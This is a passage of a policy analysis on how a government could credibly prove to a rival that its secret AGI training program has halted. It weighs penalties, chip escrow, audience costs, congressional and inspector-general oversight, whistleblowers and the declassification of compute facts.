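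The penalty can work without revealing who is honest. A government that had planned to cheat might agree to the penalty and then really stop. Its rival would have learned nothing about its intentions, but would be safe for as long as the penalty remained large enough. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the distinction between commitment and signaling, which earlier scholars had often muddled. In Patell and Guest's basic model, too, a large enough penalty for breaking the promise makes both restrained and aggressive states promise restraint and keep their word. They find that tying hands can separate the two only if the aggressive state would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused.

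The calculation leaves out several things that could make the penalty fail.

The cheat's gain may be much larger than 100. If secret progress could give the cheat a decisive advantage worth 1,000, p would have to be at least 33 times q. With a 50 percent chance of catching the cheat, the penalty would have to be at least 2,000, and the chance of a false alarm could be no more than 1.5 percent.

Someone must also be able to enforce the penalty. Suppose investigators catch half of all cheats, but by then the cheat is so powerful that there is only a 20 percent chance of enforcing the penalty against it. The effective value of p is then 10 percent, while an honest state still bears the full penalty after a false alarm. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this is the case in the third row of the table, where no penalty works.

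Time affects both probabilities. If monitors have a 5 percent chance of finding a forbidden project each month, a project that takes 24 months has a 71 percent chance of discovery, and a penalty of about 141 deters it. With three times as many chips, the same project might take eight months, which lowers the chance of discovery to 34 percent and raises the penalty needed to almost 300. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies this problem in a model of a pause between the United States and China. Computing capacity keeps growing while both sides comply, so a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability has not changed. A penalty that was large enough on the first day may be too small a year later. This is another reason to include new chips and data centers in the halt.

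The risk of a false alarm also grows with the length of the halt. The paper applies its model to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the two countries to pause from 2035 to 2040. If an honest state faced a 0.5 percent risk of a false alarm each month, the risk over those five years would be 26 percent. If being believed for the whole period were worth 30 to the state, it would accept a penalty of at most about 115, already below the 141 needed at the start. A halt of that length would need some way to clear up false alarms before anyone imposed the penalty.

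Both sides have to agree roughly on these numbers. A rival that thinks p is 10 percent will not be reassured by the halting state's belief that it is 50 percent. A leader might also refuse a small risk of losing something enormous, even when the average loss is acceptable.

### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest name two reasons why promises about very powerful AI are hard to believe. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that restrains a state today may not restrain it once AI has made it far stronger. A fine of $100 billion is large for any government now, but might seem trivial to one whose economy had grown tenfold. Other countries would also be less able to punish the state, and it might care less about what they thought.

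The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Leaders lose elections, and those who stay can change their minds. A rival may especially expect them to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Standard signaling models leave this out because they give a state a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive, which its actions may reveal. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attack only if the chance of a shift to aggression is no more than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from the shift. This has the same form as the K/L rule for how sure a rival must be that a program has stopped. If war would do a tenth as much harm as the shift, the rival will tolerate a 10 percent chance of a shift. At 5 percent a year, the cumulative chance would exceed that limit within three years.

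Both problems arise in the paper because the United States already has the decisive advantage when it has to keep its promise. A state that promises to stop building would break its promise earlier, by starting a forbidden training run perhaps months or years before the resulting system gives it an advantage. When the run starts, the state's chips still need power, its economy still depends on trade, and its rival can still attack.

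The power shift problem is therefore smaller for a halt, provided that someone notices the violation early. It returns in full if the state can finish the program in secret. It also returns if the program was close to a decisive capability when it stopped, because a few more weeks of training might then be enough. Ordinary penalties can therefore be useful to a government that halts early, but not if it waits until the last moment.

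Type shift is a problem for a halt too, and could be a worse one, since a halt may have to outlast several governments. But unlike in Patell and Guest's model, the rival can watch for a restart and respond then, instead of attacking now because a future president might restart the program. Waiting is safe if the program would need longer to restart and gain a decisive lead than the rival would need to notice and act. If restarting and pulling ahead took 18 months and the rival needed six, a change of leadership would be alarming, but the rival would still have time to respond. If they took two months, the rival would have to judge the intentions of leaders who were not yet in office.

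Dismantling clusters shows sincerity and also makes a restart take longer. That delay constrains the current government, and it constrains the next one much more than a speech would.

The paper's finding about sunk costs applies here almost unchanged, because a cheating state still gains more from being believed than an honest one does. Patell and Guest also doubt that developers can guarantee how AI systems behave, but this is less relevant here. They consider building AI that would refuse to help attack other countries, and point out that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A state that has stopped training does not have to prove how systems it never builds would behave. It does have to show that it has no unknown systems, which is also one of the hardest parts of their proposal.

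### Putting chips or money in escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest discuss it as a reducible cost that can in principle be as large as necessary, but they say that it lies far outside normal security policy and that the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today.

A halting state could deposit money, gold or chips. Money is easy to value, but locking it up is expensive even if nothing goes wrong. In the first row of the table, a deposit of 200 is just enough. A 5 percent risk of a false alarm costs the honest state 10 on average. If it also loses 2 percent of the deposit each year because it cannot invest the money, it loses another 20 over five years. The total of 30 uses up everything the state gains from being believed.

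To get around this, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Because the United States could still use the chips, the deposit could last indefinitely. Their version allows remote training, which a state that has stopped scaling would have to give up. That state could still run finished models on the chips, and the host might be able to check that it was doing nothing else.

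Depositing chips abroad, unlike depositing money, also removes training capacity from the state's territory. But the program would lose more than a company would by moving the same machines, because it could hardly run secret intelligence work in a foreign building. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If their value halved every two years, a $9 billion deposit of 300,000 chips would be worth $2.25 billion after four years, so the state would have to keep adding to it.

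Choosing the host may be harder than choosing the deposit. A close ally might be unwilling to seize American property, making a cheat less likely to lose its chips. A country friendly to the rival might seize them on weak evidence, making an honest state more likely to lose its chips. The host also needs plenty of electricity, about 450 megawatts for 300,000 H100s, and enough security to stop the owner taking the chips back. Splitting the deposit between two or three hosts would reduce dependence on any one of them but complicate the decision to seize it.

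A fixed rule could leave the host less discretion. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025. The sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so even an automatic penalty depended on other governments to enforce it.

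A more extreme version would remove people from the decision. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to important military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike. For a halt, the trigger could instead be a forbidden training run. But the state could build new data centers without the switch, and an adversary might forge the signal to shut down the existing ones. The larger the automatic penalty, the more certain the halting state would want to be that nobody could trigger it falsely.

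The deposit also has to stay large enough to deter cheating until the halt ends. Suppose a state deposits 400 and gets it back in five equal yearly payments. After the third payment only 160 remains, less than the 200 required in the first row of the table, so a state that planned to cheat could wait until then. Returning the whole deposit at the end has a similar problem, because the state can resume scaling the next day. Patell and Guest suggest holding the deposit until some time after the state reaches a certain level of AI development. For a halted program, it might be better to return the deposit when the rival agrees that the halt can end, although this gives the rival a reason to keep refusing.

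No deposit is certain to restrain a state that expects to dominate everyone else. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. The case shows that a government can value its strategic aims above a very large sum, although the reserves were not a deposit against an invasion and Russia may not have expected to lose them. A state with a decisive AI advantage might also be able to replace its deposit or take it back by force. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts, and having the holder destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack.

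A halt allows the host a simpler precaution, which is to take the deposit at the first proven breach of the training limit, while the state still needs the money and cannot easily recover the chips.

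## Public promises and the overseers who could see them broken

A public promise is much easier to arrange than a deposit of chips abroad. But it restrains a government only if breaking it would hurt that government, and when the program is secret, whether it would hurt depends on who would find out.

### What a broken promise costs a leader

The standard account of audience costs comes from Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, two leaders in a public dispute choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The one who backs down suffers an audience cost, a loss of standing with the people who watched, and this loss grows as the confrontation goes on. A bluffer does best to give up early, while the loss is small, so the longer a leader stays in the dispute, the more likely he is to be willing to fight.

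With a halt, the leader would break the promise by restarting the program. Suppose a president announces that it has stopped and will not resume during his term. Let G be what he would gain from a secret restart, and A the political price he would pay if the public turned on him. Let d be the chance that the public finds out, and s the chance that it then wants to punish him. The promise restrains him when

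d × s × A > G

Most research on audience costs is about the disapproval leaders face at home when they don't follow through on a public commitment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this, using survey experiments. In the basic scenario, a foreign country invades its neighbor, and the American president either stays out or threatens to intervene and then does nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat, even though he stayed out in both versions.

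Tomz also found that the president lost more public approval for backing down the further he had escalated. But Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that the loss grew only when he backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz found no sign that backing down after a show of force hurt his approval more than backing down after a verbal threat. If assurances work the same way, a president can do little to make his promise more binding, and a solemn address to the nation may commit him little more than a press release would.

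Party loyalty seems to matter less than one might expect when people judge a leader who backs down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans punished Donald Trump as much as Democrats did for making a threat and then backing down.

All of this concerns threats, whereas a promise to halt is an assurance. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that assurances matter only when war would follow without them, which could be the case if a rival is considering a strike. But their model assumes that leaders suffer politically at home for breaking an assurance, and the evidence for that is mixed. In one experiment, Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Makito Takei and a coauthor later could not reproduce the result, as Takei (2025)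 reports in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*.

That article is mainly about foreign audiences. In May 2024 Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. He told about half of them that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This cut the share of people who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The drop for Japan, an American ally, was 5 points and could have been due to chance. The broken promise did not clearly reduce people's willingness to work with either government on other issues.

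A state that broke its promise to stop scaling might therefore lose the most credibility with people who already see it as a rival. This helps, since the rival is the main audience for the promise. But if the rival trusts the state very little to begin with, the state has little credibility to lose.

A record of keeping promises can also make new ones more believable. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro presented 1,028 Americans with a hypothetical crisis in which China demands recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had broken the deal by pressing Vietnam for more. The kept deal raised belief in China's assurance by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale, which more than offset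 the drop of about 0.2 points when respondents were told that China had military superiority in the region. Takei objects that China also behaved more aggressively in the broken-deal version, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the broken promise itself.

A government can't build such a record with a secret AGI program, because any promises it kept about the program are secret too. It would have to rely on its reputation from other fields, such as arms control. The finding about strength also implies that the later a state halts, the more reason a rival has to doubt its assurances, because its AI will be more powerful by then.

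### Doubts from history

Historical studies are less encouraging than the surveys. A 2011 study by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had mattered much. Fearon uses President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis as an example, but neither study found that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took much account of the political damage Kennedy would suffer at home if he backed down.

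Ordinary people seem to expect foreign leaders to lose public support at home for making empty threats. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. When the leader made an empty threat, the share who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower than when he made no threat. The drop was similar for a democracy (27.1 points) and a dictatorship (30.0). But the respondents had just read a short summary of the dispute, whereas a head of government has to notice the signal among everything else that is going on.

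Case studies may also miss the promises that worked best. A leader who expects a heavy penalty for breaking his word keeps it, so the penalty never appears in the historical record. Some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*. They estimated them indirectly for 125 countries by finding the values at which a model of escalating disputes best fitted what those countries had done. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on how well the model describes real disputes.

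A more basic objection is that leaders avoid binding themselves. Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that governments almost always keep the freedom to stay out of "the wrong war". According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough for a member to stay out of an ally's war without clearly violating the treaty. Leaders who want more credibility tend to sink costs instead, but sunk costs are often poor evidence of a halt in scaling.

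Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war, and says that the balance between credibility and flexibility may differ for other commitments. But a leader who stops an AGI program similarly fears being bound by the promise while a rival overtakes him. Arms-control treaties usually address this fear by allowing withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A president who announced a halt would probably insist on a similar exit. An explicit exit clause with a notice period would weaken the promise less than vague wording would, because invoking the clause would openly warn the rival.

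China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders could still be punished for breaking a promise. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that leaders in most kinds of autocracy can face punishment comparable to that in a democracy, as long as powerful insiders can work together to remove the leader and foreigners can see this. The main exceptions are personal dictatorships, where the leader controls the people who might remove him. Insiders could even police a secret program more easily than voters could, since a government can brief 20 senior party members on a program it hides from the public. But an outsider would have to know whether those 20 people were really informed and whether they dared to act.

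### Breaches that nobody hears about

Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asks how citizens learn enough to punish a leader. They can listen to the leader and the opposition, who both have political motives, or to the media, whose reports may be inaccurate or biased. When a program is secret, opposition legislators who know about a breach may not mention it in public, and reporters have few documents to work from.

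Suppose voters would punish a secret restart as severely as Tomz's respondents punished an empty threat, but have only a 10 percent chance of hearing about it during the president's term. The expected loss is then 1.6 points of approval, which a president could also lose over a rise in gasoline prices.

News of a breach may also come too late. The National Security Agency (NSA) began intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants in October 2001. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. One of the example sites could train the trillion-parameter model in five weeks. If a training run that broke the promise stayed secret for four years, the president who ordered it might have left office, and the resulting model might already have helped to build several successors.

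Even then, voters might not mind. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Some voters would welcome news that a secret restart had put the country two years ahead of China.

The public's reaction to a restart probably depends on why the program halted. If the government halted it as part of a deal with Beijing, restarting would mainly break a promise to a rival. But if the government had told citizens that it could not control its own systems, restarting would put those citizens in danger. A leader who wants to be held to his promise should therefore also give the public the safety reason, if it is true.

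### Overseers in place of the public

A few people with access to the program could check on the public's behalf whether the state is keeping its promise. They would need to be able to see a breach and be free to tell someone who would act on it. The American institutions that might fill this role differ on both points.

| Overseer | What it can see | Whom it may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, enforcing a funding ban | Budget requests and spending reports | The public about the ban; cleared members about secret spending |
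| Defense committees with full reporting | Annual reports and closed briefings | Cleared colleagues and staff |
| Inspector general | Most records and employees in the department | The department's head and Congress; the public, in unclassified summaries |
| Cleared outside auditors | Whatever a statute or contract opens to them | The body that appointed them; the public, if their mandate allows it |
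| Whistleblowers | The daily work of their own unit | An inspector general and, through that office, committees of Congress |

#### A funding ban

Congress could forbid the government to spend money on training above the halt's limit. It should do this in permanent law, because a clause in a spending bill lapses after a year. The text would be public and would bind later presidents until Congress repealed it. The Antideficiency Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, though nobody is known to have been convicted under it.

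A restart, however, would need very little money. Once the program owns 100,000 H100s, the main extra expense of training for five weeks is electricity. Training at 150 megawatts would use about 126,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $9 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. Budget examiners are unlikely to notice that amount in an appropriation for running finished models. The ban would be much more effective against buying new chips, since 100,000 more H100s would cost $3 billion.

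Officials have also found other sources of money. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Members of President Reagan's staff kept the rebels supplied with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. Some of them argued that the ban did not apply to the National Security Council, where they worked. A ban on scaling would have to cover every agency and money from any source.

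Congress may deliberately leave a gap between what it bans in public and what it allows in secret. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal records for signs of terrorism. But a classified annex allowed parts of the work to continue, and some of it moved to an office at the NSA under new names.

#### Full reporting to committees

Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon bar "waived" status, which leaves most congressional committee members uninformed, for all programs derived from AI. Alternatively, they suggest that Congress amend 10 U.S.C. 119, the law on special access programs, to forbid the waiver for certain AI-derived weapons. They want to reassure rivals about new weapons, but the same change would help show that a training program had halted. They warn that a special rule for AI could lead a rival to think such weapons are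 on the way.

Wider reporting matters partly because legislators need expert help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate it. He was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and the secrecy rules did not let him consult either. A senator told that a cluster had switched from training to inference would be equally unable to evaluate that claim without expert help.

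Agencies do not always report what they should. In June 2009, CIA director Leon Panetta told the intelligence committees about a counterterrorism program that his agency had kept from them since 2001.

Legislators who know the truth may also be unable to tell the public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee hearing. But few members have tried this, and one who did would risk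 losing access to secrets.

A halted program could partly solve this problem with a statement agreed in advance. Each year, the chair and the senior minority member of each committee could sign one unclassified sentence saying they had seen no evidence of training above the limit. If one of them stopped signing, the public would be warned without learning any secret. The minority member would have no reason to protect a president from the other party, but she might withhold her signature just to embarrass him, so a missing signature should start an inquiry rather than count as proof.

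#### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are investigators inside a department who have a legal right to its records. The Pentagon's inspector general could question engineers, demand documents and copy the logs that show which jobs a cluster ran. No other domestic overseer is as well placed to check from the inside whether a program has stopped scaling.

However, the Secretary of Defense can stop one of these investigations to protect national security, though he has to explain this to Congress. An agency can also delay telling its inspector general about a program. The NSA began its warrantless program in October 2001 but did not clear its inspector general for it until the following year. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled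 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

#### Cleared outside auditors

Auditors from outside the department would not depend on it for their careers. The closest precedent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency whose members hold security clearances. The board studied classified files on the NSA's collection of phone records and reported publicly in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A similar board for AI could hire engineers and publish a yearly finding on the halt.

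The privacy board's formal independence did not protect it for long. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with too few to function normally.

Auditors also need a reliable list of what they are auditing. The Pentagon failed each of its first eight annual financial audits, from 2018 to 2025, partly because it could not fully account for its property. Without a complete list of what the Pentagon owns, an auditor cannot rule out that it has a few thousand unrecorded chips.

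#### Whistleblowers

An engineer in the program would probably know that scaling had restarted before any overseer did. If she worked for an intelligence agency, a 1998 law would let her take an "urgent concern" to its inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

Complaints are vulnerable because they pass through officials who may want to stop them. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress got it weeks later, after a public dispute, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the next year.

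Using the proper channels may not protect a whistleblower either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took his concerns about a surveillance project to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional staff, and later talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped those charges the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career.

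An engineer in a special access program is not allowed to describe her work even to an investigator, unless the investigator is on the access list. Congress has made an exception to such rules before. A December 2022 law created a secure channel for reporting secret programs related to unidentified flying objects and overrode the nondisclosure agreements of people who used it. The Pentagon office that examined claims of such programs said in 2024 that it had found none. Some witnesses had apparently come across real secret programs unrelated to these objects.

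A similar law could let staff report forbidden AI training to cleared investigators. Staff would make similar mistakes, because someone who sees a busy cluster may not know whether it is training a model or running one.

#### How many overseers are enough

Suppose each overseer has a 30 percent chance of catching a secret restart and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If three of them work independently, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one catches the restart and a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With seven, the chances rise to 92 and 30 percent. In the earlier penalty example, the chance of catching a cheat had to be at least 3.3 times the chance of a false alarm. Three overseers meet that condition, but seven do not, even though they are more likely to catch a restart. A government with many overseers would therefore need a second body to check each alarm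 before anyone imposed a penalty.

The overseers may not be independent either. If they rely on the same cluster logs, one convincing forgery could fool them all, and the chance of catching the restart could stay near 30 percent. Overseers who look at different things are more useful. For example, the inspector general could check the logs while the committees followed chip purchases and whistleblowers reported what the researchers were doing.

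### Telling the rival in private

A president who wants to avoid a public admission could give the assurance only to the rival. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk. If voters never hear the promise, they cannot punish a leader for breaking it.

Governments use private messages anyway, and Shuhei Kurizaki offers a reason in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). In his model, both sides have a domestic audience, so a public threat commits the sender but also makes giving in humiliating for the receiver. A private threat is less credible but easier to give in to, and Kurizaki shows that it can be just as effective. A private assurance might have a similar advantage. A Chinese leader could quietly drop plans for a strike without seeming to have trusted an American promise, whereas a public exchange would invite hard-liners to object. Privacy would only make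 it easier for him to act on the assurance, though, and he would still need a reason to believe it.

Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that secret actions can give a rival reason to believe a state's signals. Cold War rivals could learn from each other's covert operations, they argue, because the operations cost money, risked escalation and would have damaged the leaders responsible if exposed. Those operations signaled a willingness to fight. To signal restraint, a state could shut down a cluster that its rival was already watching and privately tell the rival when to look.

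A secret promise may also constrain a leader if the other side could expose it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The Soviet Union could see whether the missiles left, and they were gone by the end of April 1963. If Washington had broken the promise, Moscow could have embarrassed the president by revealing the deal.

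A rival that privately learned of a halted AGI program could likewise threaten to reveal it. The threat would be strongest, and the government's promise therefore most credible, if the government had lied to its own citizens about the program. But the rival might also use the secret for blackmail even if the government kept its promise.

The messenger matters because a diplomat who is not on the program's access list could sincerely repeat something false. Patell and Guest propose involving the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who helps oversee special access programs. Such an official would know whether the program had stopped and could answer questions about it. Patell and Guest also favor regular meetings, where the United States could renew its assurance as its leaders changed and find out whether the rival believed it. This would help if the halt had to last through several elections.

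A government can also make a general promise in public and give the rival details in private. CSET points out that several signals sent together may contradict one another. If the private promise covered contractors and the public one did not, for example, the rival would have to guess which one the government meant to keep. The congressional committees would also need to see the private text, because otherwise only the executive branch and the rival could tell when the government had broken the private promise.

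## Deciding which compute and data-center facts to declassify

Unless the government releases facts that a rival can compare with its own intelligence, the rival has only a diplomat's word that the program has stopped. Those facts can still do harm after a halt. A rival could use the number of chips at a site to check the diplomat's claim, but also to plan an attack or to work out how far behind it is.

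In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the rival's problem into checking that the state's declared uses of computing follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared uses, at known data centers or hidden ones. Published facts help mostly with the declared uses. A list of three sites is no evidence against a fourth, although it gives the rival totals to test later, for example by matching chip counts to production records.

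### What each fact would prove and give away

| Fact released | What it helps to prove | What it gives away | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site locations | Which buildings the halt covers | Targets for attack, sabotage and spying | Satellite images, power lines, building permits |
| Chip numbers and types | The most training the sites could do | Capability; how fast the program could restart | Purchase records, visits to the sites |
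| Power capacity and use | How many chips can run at once | Weak points in the supply; when the site is busy | Heat in satellite images, data from the grid |
| Dates and sizes of past training runs | How far the program had got | The size of the lead; the pace of work; hints about methods | Comparison with chips and power, and little else |
| Budgets | That large purchases have stopped | Priorities and suppliers | Published appropriations, suppliers' accounts |
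| Staff numbers | That researchers have moved to other work | Skills; people to recruit or threaten | Job advertisements, publications, interviews |

Locations are probably the easiest facts to release. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. A rival with good satellites may already know where every large data center is, but not which ones the secret program uses. Releasing a list of those sites would help the rival's inspectors, but it would also help the rival plan an airstrike.

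Chip numbers limit how much computing the declared sites could do. For the three example sites together, the limit is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a month. The rival could also use these numbers to estimate how much training the state could do in the first month after a restart.

Power capacity gives a rougher ceiling. Chips that are twice as efficient can do twice as much computation on the same supply, so the figure is of little use unless the state also names the chip. Cutting the supply is more useful than reporting it. If the state removed transformers to cut one example site from 150 megawatts to 15, the site would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and new transformers would be hard to install without being noticed. But the site could still reach the low limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

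The history of training runs is much more sensitive. Suppose a rival's largest run used 10^26 FLOP, and the state reveals that its own largest used 10^27. If the rival's training computation grows fivefold a year, the rival knows it needs about 17 months to catch up, or about ten months if its algorithms also improve threefold a year. The rival may also learn when to expect the state's next model, if there is one.

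Vaguer figures protect the state's lead but weaken its proof. One example site can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the state reports 5 × 10^26 of training and 6 × 10^26 of inference, the remaining 1.6 × 10^26 is enough to train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. If it says only that training took "between 10^26 and 10^27", the range could hide the training of seven such models.

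Budgets and staff numbers support the other figures but prove little alone. The United States has published the total for its national intelligence program since 2007, when it was $43.5 billion, without saying how agencies spent it. A similar total for AI would show whether the state had stopped spending billions of dollars on chips, but a restart using chips the program already owned would cost too little to stand out. A fall from 800 researchers to 100 would reassure a rival if it could find out where the other 700 had gone, but the state could hardly name them without exposing them to foreign recruiters.

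Each fact also reveals more when an analyst combines it with others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that regular reports of chip use, combined with data on power consumption, hiring and supply shipments, could reveal a laboratory's development schedule. Outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. The state cannot take back a published figure, so it also has to consider what better AI systems might infer from the same data in ten years.

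### How openness can endanger the state

The state can't safely publish everything, because openness carries military risks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that these risks are the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. In the paper's model, one state might secretly arm, and the other can attack or build up its own forces in response. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be likely enough to detect secret arming that it isn't worth trying, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up than keep the deal.

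The requirement for transparency can be written, leaving out the model's discount for future gains, as

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

For a halted AI program, λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices the work if it has not yet succeeded. The work costs k, and the state gains G if it succeeds. The state loses the deal, worth S, if the work succeeds or the rival notices it, so S is multiplied by the chance that either happens.

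With S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the rival needs at least a 39 percent chance of detecting secret work if that work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the rival needs at least a 94 percent chance of detecting it. If any monitoring that catches more than 70 percent of violations would also show the rival how to cripple the sites, a deal is possible when the chance of success is 10 percent but not when it is 20 percent.

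Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open up until the rival was nearly certain to notice a violation. This result depends partly on the assumption that monitoring never produces a false alarm. If false alarms were possible, a state might refuse even monitoring that revealed none of its other secrets.

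Declassification can expose weaknesses as well as strengths. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because it feared they would reveal how weak those forces were. France refused to accept limits without inspections because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed inferior. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. A government that halts its AGI program might be in Britain's position. If the program was less advanced than its rival feared, full disclosure would end that fear and any caution it had produced.

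The severity of the trade-off depends on what has to be monitored and what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production needs a few large plants and takes a long time, while the weapons work can be done at many military bases and looks like testing ordinary explosives. Large pretraining runs resemble production. Research into better algorithms is closer to the weapons work, so a state would have to reveal far more to show that it had stopped this research.

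Declaring a secret program's site is also difficult because its chips sit in government buildings, possibly next to racks that run intelligence work. The state could reduce this problem by moving the intelligence work elsewhere before it declares the site. But a rival that saw equipment leaving shortly before the declaration might reasonably suspect the state of removing evidence, so the state should announce the move before making it and leave the training chips in place.

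#### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman has also worked with Tristan Volpe on technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Daley applies two of their ideas to AI: how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are fairly easy to recognize and have no other purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between these cases because they are conspicuous, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, spies and soldiers.

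This classification can change, sometimes with a government's help. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the plan required inspections of both, which the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in underground silos and Soviet space rockets looked different from them. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits that each could check by satellite.

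A halted program could make inference easier to tell apart from training by running finished models only at sites without the fast connections between chips that large training runs need. If it also published the design of those sites, a rival would have to confirm that the connections were missing, which is easier than learning what every chip computed. The sites could still be used for small training runs that a low FLOP limit would forbid, or for generating training data by inference.

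#### What a state can afford to reveal

Better instruments do not necessarily remove the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that helps to monitor an agreement may also improve espionage, making the agreement riskier to join. Daley describes a cycle that could make this worse, in which a state that fears what analysts will infer releases less, its rival is left with more doubt, and the rival's hawks cite that doubt to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers depended on political judgments about how much doubt to accept, as well as on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

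In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study secret military capabilities, which can't impress an adversary that doesn't know about them but may stop working once it does. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Their theory concerns states that want to show strength, but a state that wants to show it has halted its AGI program must also worry about what an adversary will do after the disclosure.

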